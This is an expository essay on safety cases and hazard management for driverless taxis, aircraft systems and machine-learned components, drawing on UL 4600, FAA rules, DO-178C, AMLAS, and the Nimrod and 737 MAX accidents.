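**Hazard log.** The log already lists failing to give way to a pedestrian. The engineers reopen that entry and add the new cause. They also find that their first repair makes the taxi brake hard for bins with nobody near them. This hazard needs a new entry because it could injure a passenger or cause a rear-end collision.

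The revised safety case adds a sub-claim to the detection claim, stating that the software separates people from objects next to them. As evidence, the company tests the software on people beside bins, post boxes and parked scooters, since the same weakness could affect all of these cases. It also adds a safety performance indicator (SPI) for how often the software merges a person with an object, and lifts the speed limit only when late detections have fallen.

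The original safety case relied on the software separating people from bins, but nobody had written that assumption down. The SPI on late detection revealed the problem because it measured late detections regardless of their cause.

In the abstract of his *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022), Koopman calls the older assumption that a car is safe for life once released a "useful fiction". Under that assumption, evidence of a defect was unwelcome and companies had reason to play it down. He wants engineers to handle field reports as ordinary daily work, without looking for someone to blame. Koopman (2024) includes feedback from the field in his definition of safety engineering.

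### Keeping a hazard log

The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required the safety case to contain essentially all the necessary material. For known hazards, a developer can keep much of that material in a hazard log. Companies lay out their logs differently, but the reopened entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-031: taxi fails to give way to a pedestrian in its path |
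| Possible harm | Death or serious injury |
| Known causes | Darkness; person hidden by a parked van; person merged with an adjacent object (added 14 May) |
| Controls | Overlapping sensors; lower speed near parked vehicles; temporary speed limit in two districts |
| Risk | High without controls; medium with them, under review |
| Evidence | Track tests and field data, each with its software version |
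| Linked claim | "Detects people crossing ahead in time to brake gently" |
| Owner | Head of perception |
| Status | Open; previously closed 2 February |
| History | Every change, with its date, author and reason |

Each entry in a hazard log could be marked as open, awaiting verification, closed, transferred or withdrawn. An entry is open until its owner has chosen controls, then awaits verification until someone has shown that they work. "Closed" means that someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has done so. The hazard still exists, and the entry stays in the log. A company may transfer a hazard to another party better placed to control it, such as a road authority, but only if that party agrees. An entry can be withdrawn if it is a duplicate or a mistake, with the reason recorded.

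The owner should not be able to close an entry alone. In a sensible arrangement, the owner proposes closure, an engineer from outside the design team checks the evidence, and a safety committee or senior manager accepts the risk. More serious hazards need more senior approval. An entry should reopen after any of these:

- an SPI linked to it goes false;
- an accident or near miss involves the hazard;
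- a control fails, or turns out never to have been in place;
- the software, the sensors or the operating area changes in a way that affects the evidence.

A hazard should be easier to reopen than to close, because an unnecessary review only takes up some engineers' time, while wrongly closing a hazard can lead to a death. Logs go out of date without this sort of routine. Abbott Risk Consulting's *iESM Volume 2* (2022), a guide to engineering safety management, has a separate section on keeping the log up to date.

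A system can sometimes be released with open entries in its hazard log, because some hazards are minor and a temporary restriction can control others. But somebody has to decide for each open entry whether release can go ahead.

### The Nimrod's unfinished entries

The Nimrod had a safety case when a mid-air fire destroyed XV230 and killed all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

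BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* reproduces.

According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". If no hazard was in both groups, the company had finished assessing only about 30%. The safety case therefore could not support a claim that the company had dealt with the known hazards, let alone the unknown ones. The percentages don't show how serious the open and unclassified hazards were, or whether the fatal one was among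 them.

The log accurately marked the unfinished entries as unfinished. According to the review, this stopped nobody because there was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, and preparing the safety case had become paperwork. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (BAE Systems, 2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures between 2001 and 2004, and apologised.

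An independent adviser did not prevent any of this, which is a reason to be cautious about how much UL 4600's independent assessor can achieve. The review proposed "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, easy to understand and written in-house, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. A developer could also use an SPI to check for the Nimrod's failure. The SPI would test the claim that the company has dealt with every severe hazard it knows of. One severe entry left open in the hazard log at release would make that claim false. Koopman and Kane's definition of an SPI allows this because it covers measurements of a company's processes as well as its cars.

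### Checking the indicators

A company that relies on SPIs is also arguing that they will reveal a failing safety case in time. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work at Volkswagen group companies or German universities, lay out this argument as a tree. The top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it: the company has defined enough SPIs, it collects and analyses violations in time, and it responds adequately.

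They then list 11 objections. One is that in an open and changing environment, no set of SPIs may be enough. Another is that a leading indicator may not leave the company enough time to act. To find out whether such objections are correct for a particular fleet, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor the SPIs. For the taxis, these would raise an alarm if:

- a taxi hits a pedestrian while every lower-level SPI looks normal, so the company is missing an early warning;
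- more late detections arrive before the engineers have finished analysing the last batch, so the company can't keep up;
- the engineers can't find a cause, so the taxis need to record more data;
- late detections continue after the repair, so the repair didn't work.

These checks are useful, and a company could add most of them cheaply. But the check for a missing early warning works only after a loss, or after some other high-level claim has failed. Ratiu and colleagues call their proposal initial work and acknowledge that the set of checks is incomplete. They had not yet validated it.

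### Updating the estimate of risk

Engineers who find that a claim in the safety argument is false cannot tell from that alone how much more dangerous the product has become. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced dynamic safety cases, in which monitoring leads to changes in the safety argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) tries to fill the remaining gap by also recalculating the risk.

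Denney and Pai are particularly worried about practical drift. Operators relax a precaution to save time, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed version becomes normal. They compare it to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit. After several such changes, the system may be much more dangerous than the one the regulator approved, even though no accident has happened.

Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. If the centre line is hard to see, a safeguard should disengage the network. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, so they start with an estimate of 75%. In service, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. Over the next ten runs, it fails four times by the original standard. Pooling the tests and the runs gives

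$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} \approx 71\%$$

The four failures also suggest that the centre line is obscured more often than expected, so Denney and Pai raise that estimate from 5% to 6.7%. This increases the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk stays in the same broad category, so the change may be acceptable. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original. That exceeds the approved limit, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

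The example also has an SPI, which allows at most two failures in ten runs. Four failures exceed this limit, yet the overall risk is still low. Engineers need both results, because the SPI identifies the safeguard that is underperforming and the calculation shows how much this affects the overall risk.

The SPI is rather prone to false alarms, though. A safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would have a 47% chance of failing three or more times in ten runs. Denney and Pai deliberately set the threshold to demand better performance than the tests had shown, and their numbers are only illustrative. But a real company would soon start ignoring an alarm that went off nearly half the time for no reason.

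The calculation also covers only the events in the model, so more data won't add a cause of runway departures that the engineers left out.

### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner propose an approach called positive trust balance, which uses feedback to justify releasing a car before its safety is certain. They point out that the driving needed to confirm that a car is safe enough can happen only after release. Traditional safety engineering avoids this circularity by assuming that the first car sold is already safe enough and will need no further safety changes. Koopman and Wagner doubt that developers can support this assumption for cars that depend on machine learning.

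They would accept a car whose expected risk is acceptable even if the uncertainty is uncomfortably large, on four conditions:

- the developer has done as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable;
- it has followed established engineering practice, including existing safety standards for conventional software;
- it monitors the cars in service and responds to every incident, including near misses;
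- it has a strong and transparent safety culture.

The conditions support one another. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a low standard at release is acceptable because updates will fix the bugs later. They also reject waiting for a clear pattern of crashes before acting, as happens with traditional recalls.

To illustrate how the approach could work, suppose human drivers cause one injury per 2 million kilometres. A developer is 90% confident that its taxi causes half as many injuries per kilometre as human drivers, but sees a 10% chance that it causes three times as many. The expected rate is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.75$ of the human rate, so the taxi looks safer on average. But the 10% chance of tripling the injury rate is still a good reason not to release ten thousand taxis.

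The developer therefore starts with a pilot of 200,000 kilometres. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every injury:

| | If the taxi is safer | If it is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries in the pilot | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Expected near misses | 2.5 | 15 |
| Chance of 8 or more near misses | 0.4% | 98% |

A rule that stops the pilot at eight near misses would almost always catch the dangerous taxi, probably before it had injured anyone. Counting injuries would not work, because even the dangerous taxi would usually complete the pilot without causing one. The near-miss rule depends on the ratio of 50 near misses to each injury. It would not detect a hazard that causes injuries without near misses, and if such hazards have a heavy tail, very few of them would appear during the pilot.

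### Who bears the risk

The most serious objection is that the company learns from people who never agreed to take part. Unlike a passenger, who chooses to get into a driverless taxi, the person standing beside the bin does not choose to be in the taxi's path.

Koopman and Wagner's main answer is that human drivers go on injuring people while release is delayed. The expected risk must already be acceptable before release, a pilot limits the number of people exposed, and near misses can reveal problems before anyone is hurt. This is a good answer if the expected risk is estimated honestly. In the invented case, raising the chance of a dangerous taxi from 10% to 25% raises the expected rate from 0.75 to 1.125 times the human rate, which removes the case for release. The people who choose that figure usually work for a company that wants to launch. Koopman warned in 2021 of significant pressure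 to deploy and asked whether teams would be able to take the time that safety needs.

Outsiders could trust the figure more easily if they could see how the developer arrived at it. Koopman and Wagner call for transparency, but a developer can meet UL 4600 without showing its safety case to anyone outside the company. A regulator could require access to the case and to the SPI readings. Without that access, the public takes on the risk of the pilot and has to rely on the company's account of how it is going.

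### Claims nobody wrote down

Koopman and Kane see SPIs as a way to reveal that the safety case missed something, although one could object that an SPI can monitor only a claim that somebody thought to make. The taxi example supports Koopman and Kane, because the SPI on late detections exposed a problem with bins that nobody had foreseen.

The SPI worked because the claim it tracked was broad. The claim "detects people in time" can fail for any number of reasons, and the SPI counts each failure whatever its cause. An SPI for the narrower claim "detects people in yellow raincoats" would have missed the bins. The broadest claim, that the taxi avoids pedestrians, covers even more causes, but its SPI responds only after somebody has been hit. Developers therefore need SPIs at several levels, and some failures will show up only in the late ones.

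Past data can also mislead developers about which claims to make. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a hypothetical emergency braking system that works badly on tight bends. Human drivers slow down before such bends, so years of field data show no problem. A driverless car that takes them faster would depend on the braking system where it is weakest. Developers relying on the field data would have had no reason to attach an SPI to braking on bends.

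Some harms also don't show up in the fleet's measurements. If a taxi stops in a narrow street and delays an ambulance without hitting anyone or entering anyone's buffer zone, every SPI in the pedestrian example would stay within its threshold. The company would hear about the delay from the ambulance crew. UL 4600's clause on using data other than SPIs gives the company a reason to collect such complaints, but someone still has to read them and recognise that the safety case needs a new claim.

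## How aviation bounds the risk of failures nobody listed

An aircraft maker can't rely on feedback as heavily as UL 4600 allows, because the first sign of a missed hazard may be a crash that kills everyone on board. Regulators therefore demand strong evidence before the first passenger flies. For most systems on a large aircraft, the main requirement is section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules. Its current text comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) final rule that took effect that September.

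The rule covers failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The more severe the condition, the rarer it must be:

| Severity | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | One or more times in the life of each aircraft | $10^{-3}$ or less |
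| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a fleet | $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Very small safety margins, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never expected in the life of the whole fleet | $10^{-9}$ or less |

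The figures in the last column come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), not from the rule itself. This circular describes one acceptable way to comply, and companies may propose another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a rule with the same number, CS 25.1309, and the FAA revised its text partly to match it.

### Starting from functions

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers start from what the aircraft and its systems do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Thrust reversers, for example, redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. They could fail to deploy on the runway, deploy on one side only, or deploy in flight. Engineers can judge how severe each of these would be without knowing whether a broken valve, a bad sensor or a software error would cause it. The assessment therefore covers deployment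 in flight even if the failure catalogue omits the broken valve.

The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of sudden wind changes ahead. Its software may be very complex, but it can fail only by giving a false alert, giving misleading information or making no prediction.

Someone still has to list the functions and work out how their failures combine. Failure conditions that are minor on their own can be catastrophic together, and an aircraft with only 50 functions has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The FAA relies on experienced engineering judgement "to ensure completeness of failure condition identification". This is a sufficiency claim like the one in ISO 21448, but easier to defend, because a list of functions is much shorter than a list of component failures and changes less from one aircraft to the next.

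Two documents from the engineering society SAE, both revised in 2023, describe the rest of the work. ARP4754B covers how to develop aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers the methods of safety analysis. After the functional hazard assessment, engineers divide each target among the parts of the proposed design, and later check that the finished design meets it. They use fault trees to work down from a failure condition to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis to work up from each part's failure to its consequences.

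At this stage engineers do need a list of failures, and the FAA accepts that it will have gaps. An analysis that starts from the individual parts usually identifies only the main ways each can fail. It could miss an intermittent short circuit that stops a monitor from detecting a fault. Engineers also can't practically examine every element of a modern microchip.

One permitted remedy is to assume that every failure of a component causes the condition under study. Suppose a chip fails once in a million hours, and engineers can explain only 60% of its failures. If they count the full rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour against the condition, their estimate includes the unexplained 40%. This works because engineers can measure how often a chip fails without knowing why. The method does not cover a design mistake present in every copy of the chip.

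### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of $10^{-9}$ dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA's history, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, which gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together.

Engineers could not check a design against this total until they had analysed every system on the aircraft. The British regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

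$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

EASA's guidance gives the same derivation. As the training company Sassofia (2024) restates it, the figure of about 100 catastrophic conditions was "assumed, arbitrarily". This assumed number took the place of a complete list, so a team working on the landing gear could have a fixed target without knowing how many such conditions other teams would find.

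If an aircraft really has 1,000 catastrophic conditions and each is exactly at the limit, they add up to $10^{-6}$ per hour. That is ten times the total allowed for systems, and as high as the all-cause accident rate that the British started with. Keeping the total at $10^{-7}$ would require a limit of $10^{-10}$ for each condition. The existing limit would still be enough if the conditions averaged $10^{-10}$, so the wrong count does no harm if most are well below the limit. But the FAA does not require such a margin. It may accept a calculated value of up to three times the limit, because failure data are rarely precise.

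This arithmetic assumes that engineers have found all 1,000 conditions and designed against each one. If they found 100 and missed 900, nobody has shown that the missed ones have probabilities anywhere near $10^{-9}$ per hour. A single missed condition with a probability of $10^{-7}$ per hour would use up the whole allowance for systems. Dividing the total by 100 therefore limits the risk from listed conditions and leaves the risk from unlisted ones to other protections.

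The number also only loosely fits the rule's definition of how often a catastrophic condition may occur, which is that nobody should expect it to occur at all. A large fleet might fly 650 million hours in its lifetime, and over that time a condition with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour has a 48% chance of occurring at least once.

The FAA warns against taking the $10^{-9}$ figure too literally. It applies only to causes that engineers can control statistically, and is not a goal for the accident rate. No test could confirm a calculation of $10^{-9}$ in a reasonable time, and the calculation does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

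### Protections that need no probability

Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. This applies even if they calculate that the part fails only once in a trillion hours. The requirement helps protect against causes nobody listed, because if an aircraft can fly safely after losing a hydraulic pump, engineers don't need to foresee everything that might stop the pump.

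The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree won't happen, but it forbids companies from using probability to argue for the exception.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the company can show that they are independent. Engineers look for shared causes in three ways:

- They examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours.
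- They study outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire.
- They check whether redundant systems share a mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance.

The FAA notes that these studies can also uncover failures nobody would otherwise have foreseen. For example, looking at where parts sit in the aircraft can reveal two hydraulic lines in the path of the same tyre, which a diagram of the hydraulic system might not show.

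The 2024 rule added limits on latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. A backup valve might be stuck for months before anyone needs it. Until then, as the FAA acknowledged, its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that was one further failure away from disaster without anyone knowing. If two failures would be catastrophic together, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the company must now show that:

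- adding further protection is impractical;
- once the hidden failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe is at most about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour;
- the probability that the hidden failure is present is at most 1 in 1,000.

The overall limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour still applies, so if the hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second failure can have a probability of no more than about $10^{-6}$ per hour.

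The FAA does not use probabilities for some equipment. It could not define suitable scenarios for analysing evacuation slides and emergency lighting because so many different events can lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### Errors that have no failure rate

Engineers can estimate a hydraulic pump's failure rate from other pumps because pumps wear out, but software doesn't wear out. If a software requirement is wrong, every aircraft in the fleet has the same error, which takes effect whenever the triggering conditions occur. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states they might enter.

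Companies can instead use development assurance, a planned process meant to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process is stricter where an error could do more harm. For software, the accepted standard is DO-178C. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes how engineers, regulators and specialists developed such standards gradually and by consensus.

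| DO-178C level | Worst condition the software could contribute to | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but at Level A someone other than the author must check more of the work, and testing is more thorough. Tests must run every statement in the program at Level C and also take every branch at Level B. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software deploys a thrust reverser only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, testers must show that the reverser doesn't deploy when just one of those conditions is unmet, whichever one it is.

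Tests based on the requirements can reveal unlisted behaviour. If they never run a piece of code, engineers have to find out why it is there. But the tests can't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot, because no code was written for it and there is nothing unrun to investigate.

Under ARP4754B, a company may develop two functions to Level B instead of the usually required Level A if they are developed independently and both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Airbus defended this kind of allowance in a comment published by EASA, and added that assigning a level is "not a Safety Objective". The allowance is reasonable for functions that work in different ways, but harder to defend for two programs that do the same job, given how often Knight and Leveson's separately written versions failed on the same inputs.

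### Is a careful process good evidence?

DO-178C's objectives concern how people develop software, so meeting all 71 does not establish a failure rate. A team could meet them while correctly implementing a bad requirement. The fault tree for a catastrophic condition usually includes failure rates for hardware but not for design errors, so a calculated total of $10^{-9}$ can exclude the errors that engineers are least able to predict.

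The FAA replies that service experience has shown that fail-safe design, together with its qualitative and quantitative guidance, continues to provide acceptable safety. In its 2019 testimony to Congress, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the agency reported that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997, and that one airline passenger had died in the previous ten years.

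Service history is strong evidence about total risk, including the risk from unlisted causes. By the zero-event rule, 30 million flight hours without a catastrophic system failure would show with 95% confidence that the total rate for a type of aircraft is below $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take ten years to accumulate those hours. Service history can therefore check the total rate of catastrophic system failures, but not a rate of $10^{-9}$ for a single failure condition.

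The safety record is much weaker evidence that development assurance is responsible. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent accidents, and American airlines may be better at preventing them than airlines elsewhere. A good record for older aircraft is also weak evidence that a novel function on a new one will be safe. The FAA gave its figures at a hearing on an aircraft model it had certified, two of which had crashed abroad within five months.

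### After an aircraft enters service

Continued airworthiness is the system for keeping an aircraft type safe after certification. American manufacturers must report specified failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA, normally within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred. Airlines have their own reporting duties. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This legally binding order may require inspections, repairs, new parts or changes to how crews fly.

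Denney and Pai point out that aviation used safety performance indicators long before anyone proposed them for driverless cars. The main difference from UL 4600 is that an aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of a type without the manufacturer's agreement.

If a company made its analysis extra conservative because it lacked data, the FAA also allows it to use later service experience to lengthen the time between checks.

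### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. In certain conditions, it lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

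Boeing's functional hazard assessment listed unintended activation of MCAS and classified it as major in normal flight, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification let Boeing keep a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. The FAA guidance in force at the time, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), also left a great deal to experienced judgement.

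The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the other alarms a faulty sensor would trigger. In the accidents, crews had to deal with these alarms while the nose kept dropping. Engineers who start from functions can identify a malfunction without knowing its cause, but they may misjudge its severity if the same cause also distracts or misleads the crew.

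Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an airworthiness directive on 7 November, as FlightGlobal reported. It described how crews should respond if the stabiliser moved by itself, but did not name MCAS.

The FAA then estimated the risk of leaving the design unchanged. A slide in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record dates the assessment to 3 December. The agency estimated 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) described all 4,800 as already in service, but airlines had only about 350 at the time.

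If all 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 45 years, the forecast would amount to $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ fatal accidents per flight hour. That is 24 times the guideline for one catastrophic condition, and the true multiple would be higher because the fleet would take years to reach full size and so would fly fewer hours. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the crashes, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

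The forecast also depended heavily on how pilots would behave. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. If the number of accidents is proportional to the share of crews who fail, raising that share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would raise the forecast from about 15 accidents to about 154. The House Transportation Committee's final report describes a ten-second MCAS test scenario that a Boeing test pilot considered catastrophic.

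Boeing worked on new software while the aircraft kept flying. This may have looked tolerable because the FAA's forecast implies less than a 1% chance of another fatal accident between early December and 10 March 2019, with 350 aircraft in service. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the deaths from the two accidents to 346. One crash can't prove the forecast wrong, but an error in the assumption about pilots is a much better explanation than bad luck.

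The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, defended the earlier decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was enough, Aerospace America reported. The feedback process had identified the dangerous function within weeks and predicted more deaths. It failed because the FAA trusted a temporary measure that relied on the same kind of assumption about pilots as the original design.

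European regulators had already seen this problem in other aircraft. In 2007, EASA adopted a rule whose guidance, published with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, warns about designs known to contribute to crew error. Companies had sometimes won acceptance for these designs by arguing that training or procedures would compensate, but EASA considers that argument often inappropriate.

In 2020, Congress told the FAA to make companies document more clearly their assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, companies should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably act in time. They should also consult pilots and human factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is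 not excessive, a company may assume in its analysis that the crew responds correctly.

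## Whether the arguments hold for learned components

Development assurance depends on written requirements. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, aviation engineers must connect what their software does to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers collect thousands of road images, mark the people in each, and run a program that adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the detector's output matches most of the markings. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so an assessor has no description to check the detector against.

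### What changes when engineers train a component

Hazards are harder to find without a full description of what the component should do. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that nobody can specify the correct output for every input, except in trivial tasks. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", for example, doesn't define what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden the person may be, or how many misses in a row are acceptable. Hazard analysts usually ask what happens when a part departs from its specification, but most of the specification for a learned component doesn't exist. Some established tests also become uninformative. A single image sent through a neural network runs nearly every line of its code, so engineers could reach the statement coverage that DO-178C demands almost immediately while learning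 very little about how well the network detects pedestrians.

Failures also depend on the training data. If few training images show wheelchair users, the detector may miss them, and engineers could not find the gap by reading the code. This weakens the search for failures, because engineers have to notice what is absent from a very large collection of images. It also weakens the residual-risk estimate, because the measured failure rate depends on the mix of test images.

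A little sensor noise or a change in the light can turn a learned component's correct output into a wrong one, and so can deliberate changes too small for a person to notice. This sensitivity mostly weakens residual-risk estimates based on selected scenarios, because a detector may behave differently at distances between the ones engineers tested. A fleet test on representative roads is less affected, because natural variations in light and distance occur in their usual proportions.

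Retraining weakens the argument that risk can be managed by fixing hazards as they are found in service. When engineers retrain a detector to fix one problem, any of its weights may change, so the repaired detector is in effect a new system. The fix can therefore invalidate part of the evidence for the rest of the detector's behavior.

### Arguing over classes of cause

Burton starts by replacing the missing specification with a contract:

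$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all inputs and $M(i)$ is the system's output for input $i$. $A$ is a set of assumptions, such as daylight and a clean camera, and $G$ is a set of guarantees, such as a box around every person within a certain distance. Nobody can prove this for every input, so Burton weakens it to a probability. If $P(i)$ is the probability of meeting input $i$ in service, the system is acceptable when

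$$\frac{\sum_{A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion. In words, the guarantees must hold often enough whenever the assumptions do.

Burton acknowledges that nobody can fully know $P$ for something as complex as automated driving. Developers therefore use the share of test inputs on which the system fails, counting each input equally. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people by day and 10% at night, and 20% of real crossings happen at night. Its true miss rate is 2.8%. A test set with only 5% night images would give 1.45%, and one with 50% would give 5.5%. Engineers can correct either figure if they know how common night crossings are, but this doesn't work for conditions that nobody recorded.

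Burton therefore considers a measured failure rate insufficient by itself in most cases. He adds evidence about how failures arise, using a chain of causes. Limits in the training data or the model produce an insufficiency, a triggering condition exposes it, and the model gives a wrong output. A safety-related failure follows only if later processing doesn't compensate. For a pedestrian detector, an analysis along these lines might look like this:

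| Class of cause | Example | Evidence from design | Protection in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Few images of wheelchair users | Miss rate measured separately for wheelchair users | Radar that reacts to any large object ahead |
| A situation the engineers don't know about | A new kind of cargo bike | Search of road recordings for unfamiliar scenes | Check for inputs unlike the training data |
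| Conditions that change after training | Winter coats, after training on summer images | Tests on images from later months | Monitoring for drift in the inputs |
| Limits of the model | Distant children occupy too few pixels | Miss rate measured by distance and height | Lower maximum speed |

With this approach, engineers don't need to list every triggering condition. If they show that the detector works for people of every height and posture, they cover many situations that nobody would have thought to list. Aviation engineers benefit in a similar way when they start from an aircraft's functions instead of its broken parts.

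The second row of the table is the difficult one, because an engineer who knows to count images of wheelchair users still can't count images of a vehicle she has never heard of. The list of classes may also be incomplete. Burton warns that some factors make protective measures less effective. One is the difficulty of explaining a model's results, which makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause. He expects that, for many applications, developers won't be able to make a convincing argument unless they restrict the scenarios or accept that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

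### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building a safety case around a learned component. It dates from 2021, and Hawkins led the team that wrote it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe its six stages, which together produce 34 items of evidence:

1. Engineers define the scope, including what the whole system needs from the component and what its other parts will do.
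2. They turn those needs into safety requirements for the model, taking account of the operational design domain.
3. They write requirements for the data and then assemble separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. They train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. They verify it on data that has had no influence on the training.
6. They put the model into the full system and test that in its operational design domain.

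Each stage ends with its own argument, based on a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The stages repeat, so engineers may go back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement after a poor verification result.

The separate verification set matters because a model can score well on the images used to build it and badly on others. But it does little against an omission repeated at every stage. If the requirements in stage 2 don't mention wheelchair users, the data requirements in stage 3 will probably omit them too, and so will the verification set. The model would then pass stage 5 with an excellent score. Evidence from outside the process, such as a fleet's recordings, is much more likely to expose the omission.

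AMLAS assumes supervised learning, in which people label the correct answers in advance. Its guidance doesn't directly fit reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

### SMIRK, a complete public example

Companies rarely publish a safety case for a learned component. Partly for this reason, Borg and colleagues, a group of Swedish researchers and engineering firms, built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in an industry-grade simulator. Its code and safety case are public. They believe their work was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators.

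SMIRK detects pedestrians with YOLO, a widely used neural network. YOLO divides each image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts boxes that may contain objects, a confidence score for each box, and the type of object. It then removes duplicate boxes.

The safety argument follows the AMLAS stages, from the needs of the braking system to requirements on the detector, then to the data, the training, the verification and the finished system. Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for the learned component within a deliberately minimal operational design domain. They report as one of their main results that even this domain required a large safety case. Adding snow, crowds and city streets would require much more evidence.

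The training images came from the simulator, so the exact position of each pedestrian was known. But Borg and colleagues found that simulated data particularly limits the value of the negative examples, the images without pedestrians. A simulated street contains only the objects that somebody chose to model. If nobody modelled a steel gantry or a roadside statue, the detector can't produce a false alarm for one in simulation. The evidence about unnecessary braking is therefore weaker than the evidence about detecting people.

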